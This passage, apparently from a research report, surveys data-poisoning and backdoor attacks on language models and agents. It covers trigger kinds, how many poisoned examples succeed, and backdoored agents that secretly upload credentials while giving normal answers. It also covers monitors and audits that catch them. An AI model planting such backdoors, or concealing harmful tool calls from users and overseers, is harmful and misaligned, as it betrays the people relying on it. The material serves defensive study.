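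### Kinds of trigger

How often a trigger occurs by accident affects how well the model can learn it and who will set it off. The frequencies below are rough estimates based on how each kind of trigger works, not measurements.

| Trigger | How often it occurs by accident | What this means for the attacker | What this means for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, such as random letters | Almost never | No clean example competes with it, but somebody has to put the string into the input | Ordinary tests will miss it, but it may stand out in the training data |
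| Ordinary words, such as a library's name | Perhaps once in 1,000 to 10,000 requests | Victims set it off themselves, but competing examples weaken it | Tests on the right subject can find it, and users may run into it |
| Topic | As often as users raise it | It works however the user words the request | A search for particular words can miss it, so tests need to cover subjects |
| Writing style | Rarely, if the style is unusual | Few users will set it off, so the attacker may have to restyle the input | No word gives it away, so tests need prompts in many styles |
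| Date | Never before the date, then in every request that states a current date | Every copy of the model can change at once | Tests before release will pass unless they state later dates |
| System context, such as a company's name in the standing instructions | In every request at the target company, and almost nowhere else | The attack can single out one customer | Only tests with the real standing instructions are likely to find it |

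An attacker can make a rare trigger out of ordinary words by requiring several of them together. Chen and colleagues describe an attack that spreads trigger words over different parts of the prompt and needs all of them, which sharply reduces accidental activations. If two unrelated words each appear in one request in 100, both will appear in about one in 10,000. But words from the same field tend to occur together, so a trigger made from them may appear much more often. Zhang and Pei (2026) also note in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* that ordinary technical terms can serve as triggers and that longer combinations misfire less often. A defender who tests one word at a time will miss this kind of backdoor, because no single word sets it off.

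Topic and style triggers have vaguer boundaries than trigger words. Chen and colleagues cite an attack that makes a model respond to any request about Joe Biden as though the user had added a hidden instruction. The poisoned examples have to mention the topic in enough different wordings for the model to learn the topic rather than one phrase. If the training data includes few examples of neighbouring topics with normal answers, little in the loss discourages the model from applying the payload to other politicians. Flynn and colleagues' warning may also apply to styles, because they vary in degree. A model trained on heavily Shakespearean prompts might not respond to a mild imitation.

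A language model has no clock, so a date trigger must rely on a date in the model's standing instructions or on clues in the conversation. Souly and colleagues cite work in which the trigger was a discussion of events that happened after the model's deployment. Clean training data doesn't include such events, so it has no examples that could weaken the trigger. Tests written before the events don't include them either. A test with an invented future date is easy to run, but it will not find a backdoor that responds only to real news.

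System context is the easiest kind of trigger for a deployer to test and the hardest for anyone else. If the booking company's standing instructions name the company, and the backdoor responds to that name, the programmers will see the payload whenever a task allows it. Someone evaluating the same model on the hub will probably never see it. The company's engineer would have missed it too, because she reran public benchmarks, which use their own instructions. Running the benchmark questions through the company's finished assistant would at least have included the trigger.

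### Inside a backdoored model

In the toy model, the weight w both detects the trigger and produces the German. Three studies by one group at Inria, the French computing research institute, suggest that these two functions are separate in a real model. The group examined Gaperon, a family of mainly English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One set of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. A backdoor planted during finetuning might work differently, especially if it is in a small adapter.

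Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads involved in a backdoor that makes models write in French or German. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers ran each model with the real trigger and with a similar fake one, copied the output of single heads from one run into the other, and measured how much this changed the model's prediction. They repeated this for ordinary language choice, comparing texts that began in English with texts that began in another language. Of the ten most important heads in each case, three to six were the same, depending on the model and the language, whereas chance would have produced almost no overlap. The trigger apparently activates the model's existing mechanism for writing French or German rather than a separate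 one.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's tokens into a single signal at the last position of the prompt. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into French words. Along much of this path, a simple classifier that could recognise French text from the model's activations (the intermediate values the network computes) classified the prompt as English.

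A defender who looked for signs of French in the middle layers would find none, even though the signal to switch to French was there. When the researchers corrupted the activations at the last position, the model stopped switching to French but also lost some of its general ability. They had less success showing that the signal was orthogonal to the model's usual representation of French, because they could not find a stable direction for French in those layers.

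*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tried to split the signal into smaller parts in the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. The autoencoder approximates an activation x as b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, hⱼ is how active that feature is, and most hⱼ are 0.

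Antoun and colleagues asked two things of each feature. A good detector is active on prompts with the trigger and inactive on ordinary text and on plain requests for a translation. They scored this with F1, which combines missed triggers and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. A feature controls the behaviour if removing it stops the switch of language, or if adding it to a prompt without the trigger causes the switch. The table gives the best results from one set of tests at layer 15 of the larger model, in which all the autoencoders had the same design and had trained on text with extra examples of the triggers:

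| Trigger | Where the autoencoder was applied | Best detector (F1) | Switched language after adding a feature | Fall in switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
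| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Each layer adds its attention output and its feed-forward output to a running total called the residual stream. All three contained features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave much control over the backdoor. A defender could use a feature in the attention output to detect the trigger, but deleting that feature would leave the backdoor working.

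The figures are the best results from several autoencoders, each tested on 100 prompts. The best detector and the best intervention did not always come from the same autoencoder. In the strongest case for French, removing the chosen features cut the rate of French answers from 82% to 3%. Some other autoencoders destroyed the backdoor by rewriting the activations alone, so the researchers could not use them to measure the effect of removing features.

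For German, removing the behaviour was also easier than causing it. Removing the chosen features stopped the German trigger from working, but none of the features the researchers added in these tests made the model answer an ordinary prompt in German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the models' training data, so it may be harder to make the model answer in German than in French. That cannot be the whole reason, because adding a feature from an autoencoder trained on different data at the same layer made the model answer in German on 93% of ordinary prompts.

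Some features detected the payload instead of the trigger. In the larger model's last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of the prompts with the trigger, but also on many prompts without it. Removing it and two similar features did not reduce the share of French answers, which went from 71% to 77%. The output language was already determined by that point, and the features reflected the result.

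The larger model also seemed to use part of the same detector for both triggers. In 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare, some features responded strongly to both the French and the German trigger. They found no such overlap in the smaller model. If large models develop a general detector for triggers, a defender who found it through one backdoor might use it to look for others. The evidence for a general detector is weak, though, because it comes from two triggers of the same design in one family of models.

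All of this work started from a known trigger. To get closer to a real audit, Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text with the triggers removed. These autoencoders still learned useful features, including the one that produced German on 93% of ordinary prompts and another that produced French on 91%. But the researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which the booking company could not have done.

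## How many poisoned examples are needed

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion parameters. Researchers used to measure a poisoning attack by its share of the training data, which made large models look safe. A model of this size might train on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that, the share an earlier pretraining study assumed, would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

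The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Most of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing well. Some of the models in the two smaller sizes got half or twice as much text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

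Each poisoned document had a short piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

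For the largest model, the poisoned share works out as follows:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion training tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. That is more than 20 times their share of the other model's data, yet the attack worked about equally well on both models. The models also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after processing the same number of poisoned documents.

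The well-known figure of 250 isn't an exact threshold, since the researchers tried nothing between 100 and 250. It also comes from training models to produce gibberish, which is an easy payload to learn. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German. This took about four batches of purely poisoned text, or some 4,100 passages, although fewer would probably have worked if they had been spread out. The amount of clean data again made little difference. The number of poisoned passages needed was about the same whether Pythia had already trained on 35,000 batches of clean text or 142,000.

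### Finetuning takes tens of examples

Finetuning is closer to the booking company's case. Souly and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They mixed the poisoned examples at random into 1,000 to 100,000 others and went through the data once. The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. In their fitted formula for Llama, S is the attack success rate, k the number of poisoned examples and N the size of the dataset:

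S = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^k)

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent on N by 14%, so the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. The formula gives these success rates:

| Poisoned examples | In a dataset of 1,000 | In a dataset of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

By this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The figures for small counts are rough, though. By a similar formula in the paper, the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo reaches 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the reported experiments took between 50 and 90, across datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues could not explain why, because OpenAI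 does not publish how its finetuning service works.

Other finetuning experiments gave similar numbers. Wan and colleagues used up to 400 poisoned examples in their James Bond attack but, according to Souly and colleagues, also found that about 100 could make a model treat an arbitrary phrase as negative. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports tests of where an attack starts to work, using three adapters for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. Average success was 31% with 15 poisoned examples, no more than 69% with 18 to 22, and over 90% with 23 or 24. Near the middle of this range, the result depended heavily on which examples the attacker poisoned, and only some sets of 22 produced an effective backdoor.

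Some attack success rates are less impressive when compared with those of models finetuned on clean data. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) trained a Llama model and a Qwen model to sort security alerts, with about 100 examples in which malicious alerts from a user called Alice were labelled harmless. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test. But when finetuned on clean data, Llama dismissed 20% of these alerts and Qwen dismissed 71%. The poison therefore accounts for 80 percentage points of the Llama result and 29 of the Qwen result.

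### Benchmark scores after poisoning

Souly and colleagues examined in detail one of their Llama models, which was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

They also gave 100 questions from each of four public tests to this model, the original Llama and a model finetuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. The tests included ARC (school science questions), PIQA (practical common sense) and XSTest (harmless questions that sound dangerous).

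| Test | Original model | Finetuned without poison | Finetuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Both finetuned models did worse than the original, so the poison was not the main cause of the drop. Part of it came from the format, because the finetuning data had no multiple-choice questions and the models sometimes explained an answer instead of giving its letter. The poisoned model did better than the clean one on all three tests of ability, possibly because its training data were more varied. Someone choosing between the two on those scores would have picked the one with the backdoor. The poisoned model looked worse only on refusals, and that ten-point difference on 100 questions could be chance.

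### Learning rate and order

Souly and colleagues found that poisoning Llama, like poisoning GPT-3.5 Turbo, took more examples at a lower learning rate. A finetuner could use a low rate as a precaution, but the model would also learn everything else more slowly, and an attacker could compensate by adding a few dozen more examples.

The attack's success also depends on where the poisoned examples appear in the training order. In the Llama experiments, it worked best when they were spread evenly through the data. Placing them all at the end worked about as well with 100 or more poisoned examples, but failed with 20. Placing them at the end also worked much less well when the learning rate fell steadily during training, as it does in many finetuning runs, because the last examples then changed the weights very little.

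The paper contradicts itself about whether poisoned examples work when placed at the start of finetuning. An appendix says that 20 were enough, but the captions of two figures describe poisoning at the start as mostly ineffective. If the appendix text is right, the result is odd, because the clean training that follows should weaken the backdoor. The researchers suggest that clean finetuning makes a model harder to poison afterwards, so 20 examples at the end are not enough. In support, they found that an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean ones than after 10,000. They say they have no good explanation.

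This uncertainty matters little in the booking company's case, because finetuning software normally shuffles the data, which gives the attacker the most favourable arrangement.

### Poison with no harmful content

The poisoned answers in the Llama experiments were harmful, so a content filter might catch them. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) instead added a single trigger word, such as "xylophone", to the end of harmful requests and gave only "Sure" as the answer. They also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. The rest of the data was ordinary instructions.

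Researchers finetuned Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, with 5 to 250 of them poisoned. Once about 50 examples were poisoned, the models began nearly every answer to a harmful request with "Sure" if the trigger was present. In 60% to 80% of cases they went on to give harmful content, although the finetuning data contained none. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The size of the dataset and the choice of trigger word made little difference to the attack's success rate.

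GPT-3.5 Turbo reached the same threshold, but unlike Llama, it answered "Sure" and stopped. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, which they think taught the model to separate agreeing from helping. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo may have copied its training data more exactly than Llama did, since every poisoned example ended after "Sure". The results fit both explanations.

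The attack was weaker when the finetuning data contained no harmful requests. The models then needed about 150 poisoned examples to say "Sure" reliably, and the smaller Llama gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it. Removing every harmful request from the data would therefore have reduced the danger considerably, but not eliminated it.

Clean data also helped to hide the backdoor. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to about 15% of requests without the trigger when finetuned on 1,000 examples, but to almost none when finetuned on 2,500. Using too few poisoned examples also made the backdoor easier to notice. With around 50, GPT-3.5 Turbo said "Sure" to some harmful requests without the trigger, but with more than 100 it almost stopped doing so.

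### When clean data strengthens the attack

Besides hiding a backdoor, clean data can help create one. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), some poisoned examples had no visible effect until the researchers added clean ones. They told a Qwen model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a copy of the same model can pick up traits from such data through subtle patterns in the numbers. A fresh copy finetuned on 5,000 of these lists alone never answered in German. A copy finetuned on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users answered 72% of questions from Michael in German and none from anyone else.

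Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the reason. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples did not show which part of the prompt went with the German, because every prompt both mentioned Michael and asked for numbers. If the model linked German to number lists, nobody would notice in an ordinary conversation. The clean examples had number lists without the German patterns, which made the name the better explanation.

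They put this into a simple statistical model. Let L be the fraction of the trait that shows up in conversations with the trigger, n_p the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The constant a describes how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c describes how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. The quantity q runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poison to 1 for clean data that match it except for the trigger and the trait. The paper's illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% if the finetuner adds 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean examples are unrelated, L stays at 3%. With 500 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 25%, however much clean data the finetuner adds.

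The experiments roughly followed this pattern. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to 0%. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen began to learn the backdoor from about 500 poisoned ones. But the formula does not account for some of the results. A Gemma model learned the behaviour without any clean data once it was trained on 50,000 poisoned lists, and when the share of poisoned lists was very low, adding more clean data weakened the attack again.

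The effect also appeared without hidden patterns in numbers. Finetuning on 600 obsolete bird names, all given in reply to Michael, made Qwen answer like someone from the nineteenth century at most 10% of the time. Adding 20,000 current bird names, given to other users, raised this to 72% when Michael asked, though the model that judged the answers was lenient. These experiments used small models and unusual payloads, and most poisoned examples openly show the model what to do. Still, a finetuner cannot assume that adding clean data makes a dataset safer. Almost 60,000 clean coding exercises could provide the contrast that lets the booking company's model connect the missing check with the payment library.

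### More complicated behaviour

Most of the payloads so far are simple, such as a change of language, a dismissed alert, or compliance with a request. An attacker may need many more examples to make an agent take a particular action. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) finetuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to send a user's passwords to an attacker once the date in its instructions reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

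No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Runs commonly reached that rate from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Like Souly and colleagues, Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this over a narrower range, varying the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiments. Their 90% criterion also excludes weaker backdoors, although one that works 23% of the time can still steal passwords. Four runs with identical data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

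The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful runs produced models that showed the backdoor behaviour on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 successful runs did. Poisoned examples are unlikely to be the majority when an attacker slips them into someone else's large dataset.

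For pretraining, the gap between simple and complicated payloads looks even wider. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained Qwen3 models with poisoned documents, then trained them on clean data to work as command-line agents. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The attack never worked with 250 poisoned documents, whether the model had 600 million, 1.7 billion or 4 billion parameters. The next table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model with a rare string of characters as the trigger. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the tasks on which it issued the command at least once.

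| Poisoned documents | Share of training data | Tasks with the command in 32 attempts | Single attempts with the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The rise in the last row is probably noise, since each row comes from one training run. A more natural trigger, a file path containing a particular company's name, worked far better. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, its success rate was 92.7% over 32 attempts and 50.9% on single attempts, averaged over three runs.

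These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiments. Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, but Hu and colleagues tested theirs after several further stages of training, which may have weakened the backdoor. Even so, the difference is too large to treat 250 as a general figure.

### Larger models

A larger model usually trains on more clean data, but it also learns more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues think this agrees with their own results, since the larger models' greater sensitivity could cancel out any protection from the extra clean data.

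Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of model size by training every size on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison. With the file-path trigger, success over 32 attempts rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Individual runs varied widely, from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7 billion. The trend is worrying, but 4 billion parameters is small, and so is the 13 billion that Souly and colleagues reached. Neither experiment establishes how much poison a leading laboratory's model would need. The evidence applies more directly to people who finetune open-weight models, because many of them use models of about this size.

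### Getting the examples into the data

The attacker still has to get the examples into a dataset that somebody uses. For pretraining, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training dataset, and far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues cite later work by Graf and colleagues (2026), which found that poisoned content can get through realistic pipelines for collecting web text.

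Less is known about how easily an attacker could get poisoned examples into finetuning data. Souly and colleagues write that developers often buy examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that few researchers have studied how practical this would be. Their experiments begin with the poison already in the dataset, so a count of 50 means 50 poisoned examples that remain after any duplicate removal, quality filtering and human review. If a curator discarded 80% of the attacker's submissions, the attacker would have to submit 250 examples for 50 to remain.

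The attacker in the booking company's case got about 300 exercises into the dataset. That is several times what the simple finetuning attacks needed, but no *SilentCall* run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90%. Training a model to leave out a security check is probably harder than the simple attacks and easier than the one in *SilentCall*, because the model has to recognise the right place in many different programs but only has to omit something, not produce an exact command. None of these experiments measured such a payload, so his chances are hard to estimate. His exercises were only 0.5% of the training data, but that gave the group that trained the model little reason to feel safe.

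## Hidden tool calls in backdoored agents

The booking company's programmers can read the code their assistant writes, and one of them might notice the missing security check. They would be less likely to notice harm if the company let the model act as an agent, which can use tools such as a command line. The model still only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and gives its input. An ordinary program called the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or writes an answer.

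Users mostly read the agent's answer, while its tool calls go into a log. A backdoored agent can therefore make a call that steals or deletes something and still give a correct answer. The call does harm as soon as the harness runs it, whereas insecure code does no harm until somebody uses it. Some harnesses ask the user to approve every call, but Pallakonda and colleagues expect people to switch to automatic approval once the model has given enough good results.

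### One request on two dates

Their attack, *SilentCall*, steals credentials when the date in the model's instructions reaches 2026. Suppose that a programmer asks an agent with this backdoor why a test server has run out of disk space. In this invented example, the tool log and the answer would compare as follows:

| | Date in 2025 | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First entry in the tool log | A command that lists disk use | The same command |
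| Second entry in the tool log | None | A command that uploads the machine's environment variables to the attacker's online storage |
| Answer on the programmer's screen | Old log files have filled the disk | The same answer |

Environment variables are settings that programs read while they run, and they often include passwords and access keys. The programmer gets a correct answer in both years. To discover the theft, she would have to open the log and read past the command she expected.

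### How SilentCall works

Pallakonda and colleagues used commercial language models to generate 9,455 conversations in which an assistant does software work by running commands. They set aside 3,181 for training and made two copies of each. The clean copy had a date between 2018 and 2025. The poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and one extra command, which uploaded the environment variables. The copies were otherwise identical, including the assistant's reply to the user.

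This pairing teaches the model when to commit the theft and to leave it out of the reply. The date is the only difference between the two prompts, so it is the only thing that predicts the theft. The reply in the poisoned copy comes from a conversation without a theft, so the model learns to answer as if it had not uploaded anything. Nothing in the training objective refers to concealment. When the researchers placed the same upload in the context of an ordinary Qwen model, more than 90% of the model's replies mentioned the upload.

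They finetuned Qwen models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters with LoRA, and trained comparison models on the clean copies alone. They then gave each model 1,000 requests from new conversations, once with an earlier date and once with a date in 2026:

| Model | Finetuning data | Correct command, earlier date | Theft, earlier date | Theft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | None | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
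| 4 billion | Clean | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion | Clean and poisoned | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| 8 billion | None | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 billion | Clean | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 billion | Clean and poisoned | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% |

The backdoored models never mentioned the upload in this test, and in more than 95% of the thefts they also gave the command the user needed. A publisher could truthfully say that either model gave the right command far more often than the original on requests like these, although both did worse on two general tests of tool use. A further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the theft when the date matched the trigger raised the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. All the triggered tests used 2026, so it is unclear whether the models would still steal credentials in 2027.

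These models trained on 3,181 poisoned examples, far more than the roughly 750 to 1,000 that the smaller runs needed. Someone who unknowingly finetuned on such data could not detect the poisoning from the training loss. Four runs on the same data ended with losses within 0.007 of one another, although one produced a much weaker backdoor than the others.

Benchmark scores were also of little use for detecting the backdoor. Averaged over 18 tests, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 before finetuning, 56.0 after clean finetuning and 55.4 with the backdoor. The smaller model fell from 52.1 to 44.9 after clean finetuning and to 45.5 with the backdoor, so the poisoning did not cause the drop. Scores on some individual tests differed more, so Pallakonda and colleagues' claim that the attack leaves no trace on standard benchmarks is too strong. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the smaller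 model scored 67.3 after clean finetuning and 56.6 with the backdoor. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the backdoored version scored higher, at 30.0 against 11.1. The researchers had only one clean model of each size, so they could not tell whether such gaps were due to chance. Someone who downloads the backdoored model would not have a clean version to compare it with.

### Three checks that caught it

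The most practical check inspects each tool call before the harness runs it. A classifier with 66 million parameters labels the call safe, warning or critical. Critical calls go to a larger language model, the judge, which also receives the conversation and decides whether the user's request warranted the call. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this monitor on 10,007 calls, 3,181 of them thefts:

| Monitor | Thefts caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
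|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

They recommend Qwen3.5-2B, which can run on the company's own machines. An agent that made 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still set off about 17 false alarms. The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because thefts made up almost a third of the test calls and the judge therefore had to examine 43% of all test calls. If nearly every call were legitimate, it would examine about 16%, and the average delay would fall to roughly 200 milliseconds.

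The perfect detection rates are limited evidence of how well detection works in general, because all 3,181 thefts used the same command. The classifier had not trained on that command, which is encouraging, but a command that uploads every environment variable to outside storage is easy to spot. The smallest judge missed two thefts that the classifier had flagged. In both cases the user was asking about credentials for the same storage service, so the upload seemed relevant.

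Someone who has the weights can test the model before using it. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, sometimes caused the backdoored models to attempt the theft without the trigger. At a temperature of 2, they attempted it on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while the clean models never did in 12,000 tries. The tester does not need to know the trigger but does need to recognise the theft. The researchers recognised it by searching for text they had put in the command themselves. They suggest using their classifier instead but did not test this. Since the classifier wrongly marks 16% of legitimate calls as critical, the tester would still have to pick out the real thefts among many false alarms.

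The remaining check compares the weights with those of the base model. For each of the weight matrices it examined, the audit calculates

D = maxₓ |F(x) − F₀(x)|

where F(x) is the share of weights with a value of at most x after finetuning, and F₀(x) is the same share before it. Any finetuning makes D larger than 0, so the auditor also has to train a clean model in the same way for comparison. The largest D in the backdoored model was 2.20 times that of the clean model at 4 billion parameters and 1.46 times at 8 billion. The backdoored models had also trained for about twice as many steps. After equal numbers of steps, the ratios were 1.95 and 1.25.

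To run this audit, a model hub would need suitable clean data and would need to know how the publisher trained the model. A dishonest publisher can misdescribe the training on the model card. Pallakonda and colleagues had the exact clean half of the training set, and they did not test how far the training recipe could differ before the comparison stopped working.

### When the attacker only supplies data

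*SilentCall* assumes that the publisher is the attacker. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who supplies poisoned examples to an honest developer, as in the booking company's case. The examples were records of agents at work, which developers use to train new agents. They tested the finetuned agents on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites.

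On τ-Bench, a privacy notice in a customer's record triggered a tool call that sent the customer's details to an outside address. On WebArena, hidden accessibility text on a page made the agent send the user's goal to the attacker's server. Neither attack required the user to type anything unusual, because the agent read the trigger during the task.

The τ-Bench training set had about 4,000 clean examples. With 200 poisoned ones, the results for Qwen models of different sizes were:

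| Parameters | Tasks completed | Tasks with theft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 33.0% | 47.0% |
| 7 billion | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 14 billion | 41.3% | 99.7% |
| 32 billion | 52.3% | 99.7% |

Boisvert and colleagues say that poisoned agents complete as many tasks as cleanly finetuned ones, but in their results the 7-billion-parameter model completed 35.4% of tasks with the poison and 41.7% without it. With 115 tasks and three trials, the difference could be chance. Even if it is real, it would not reveal the poisoning to a customer, because the model completed only 22.6% of tasks before finetuning and the poisoned version looks like a clear improvement.

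The attack needed far fewer poisoned examples than the one in *SilentCall*. On τ-Bench, it succeeded 97.1% of the time with 100 poisoned examples, 1.0% with 80 and never with 40. On WebArena, whose training set had about 45,000 examples, it succeeded 99.1% of the time with 454 poisoned examples and never with fewer than 225.

Part of the difference comes from how long the models trained. Boisvert and colleagues adjusted all the weights and went through the τ-Bench data five times, so 100 poisoned examples gave 500 training exposures. Pallakonda and colleagues trained an adapter and went through their data twice, so 1,000 examples gave 2,000 exposures. A long privacy notice may also be an easier trigger to learn than the difference between 2025 and 2026. In any case, 750 is not a general minimum for agents, and the 300 poisoned exercises in the booking company's dataset look more dangerous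 than *SilentCall* alone would suggest.

At a poison rate of 5% on WebArena, a trigger made of ordinary text worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues likewise found that a natural file path worked better than a rare string. A data audit that looks for strange strings could therefore miss the more effective triggers.

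Some payloads are also harder to hide. When trained to visit the attacker's website instead of leaking the user's goal, the WebArena agent visited the site 69% of the time but completed only 5% of its tasks. Leaking the goal adds one step and lets the agent continue its task, whereas visiting the website diverts it from the task.

An attacker may not have to supply the examples directly. Some developers let a strong agent explore websites and then train a smaller one on the records. Boisvert and colleagues put hidden instructions on pages that the strong agent visited, which left 1,242 poisoned records among about 54,000. The smaller agent later obeyed the same instructions in 91.7% of WebArena tasks. But it had obeyed them 41% of the time before finetuning, so training made an existing weakness worse.

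General-purpose safety filters did not help much. Even with LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian checking what the agents read and did, thefts succeeded in almost every τ-Bench task with the 7-billion-parameter model, and in 85% to 95% of WebArena tasks. Filters also missed much of the poison in the training data. When the attacker supplied poisoned WebArena examples directly, the filter that flagged the most caught 7.5% of them, but also flagged 9.3% of the clean examples. Another filter caught 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena records that came from pages with hidden instructions, and flagged no clean ones. That would still have left more than 350 poisoned records, and the direct attack had started working with 225.

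These tests used different filters and payloads from *SilentCall*'s, so their results don't necessarily contradict those of its monitor. LlamaFirewall checked for malicious prompts, insecure code and hidden characters, and a call that sends a customer's record to a web address contains none of these. Whether the call is legitimate depends on what the customer asked for. *SilentCall*'s judge takes the request into account, but the researchers tried it only on a command that the classifier had already rated highly suspicious.

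### Personal details and secret keys

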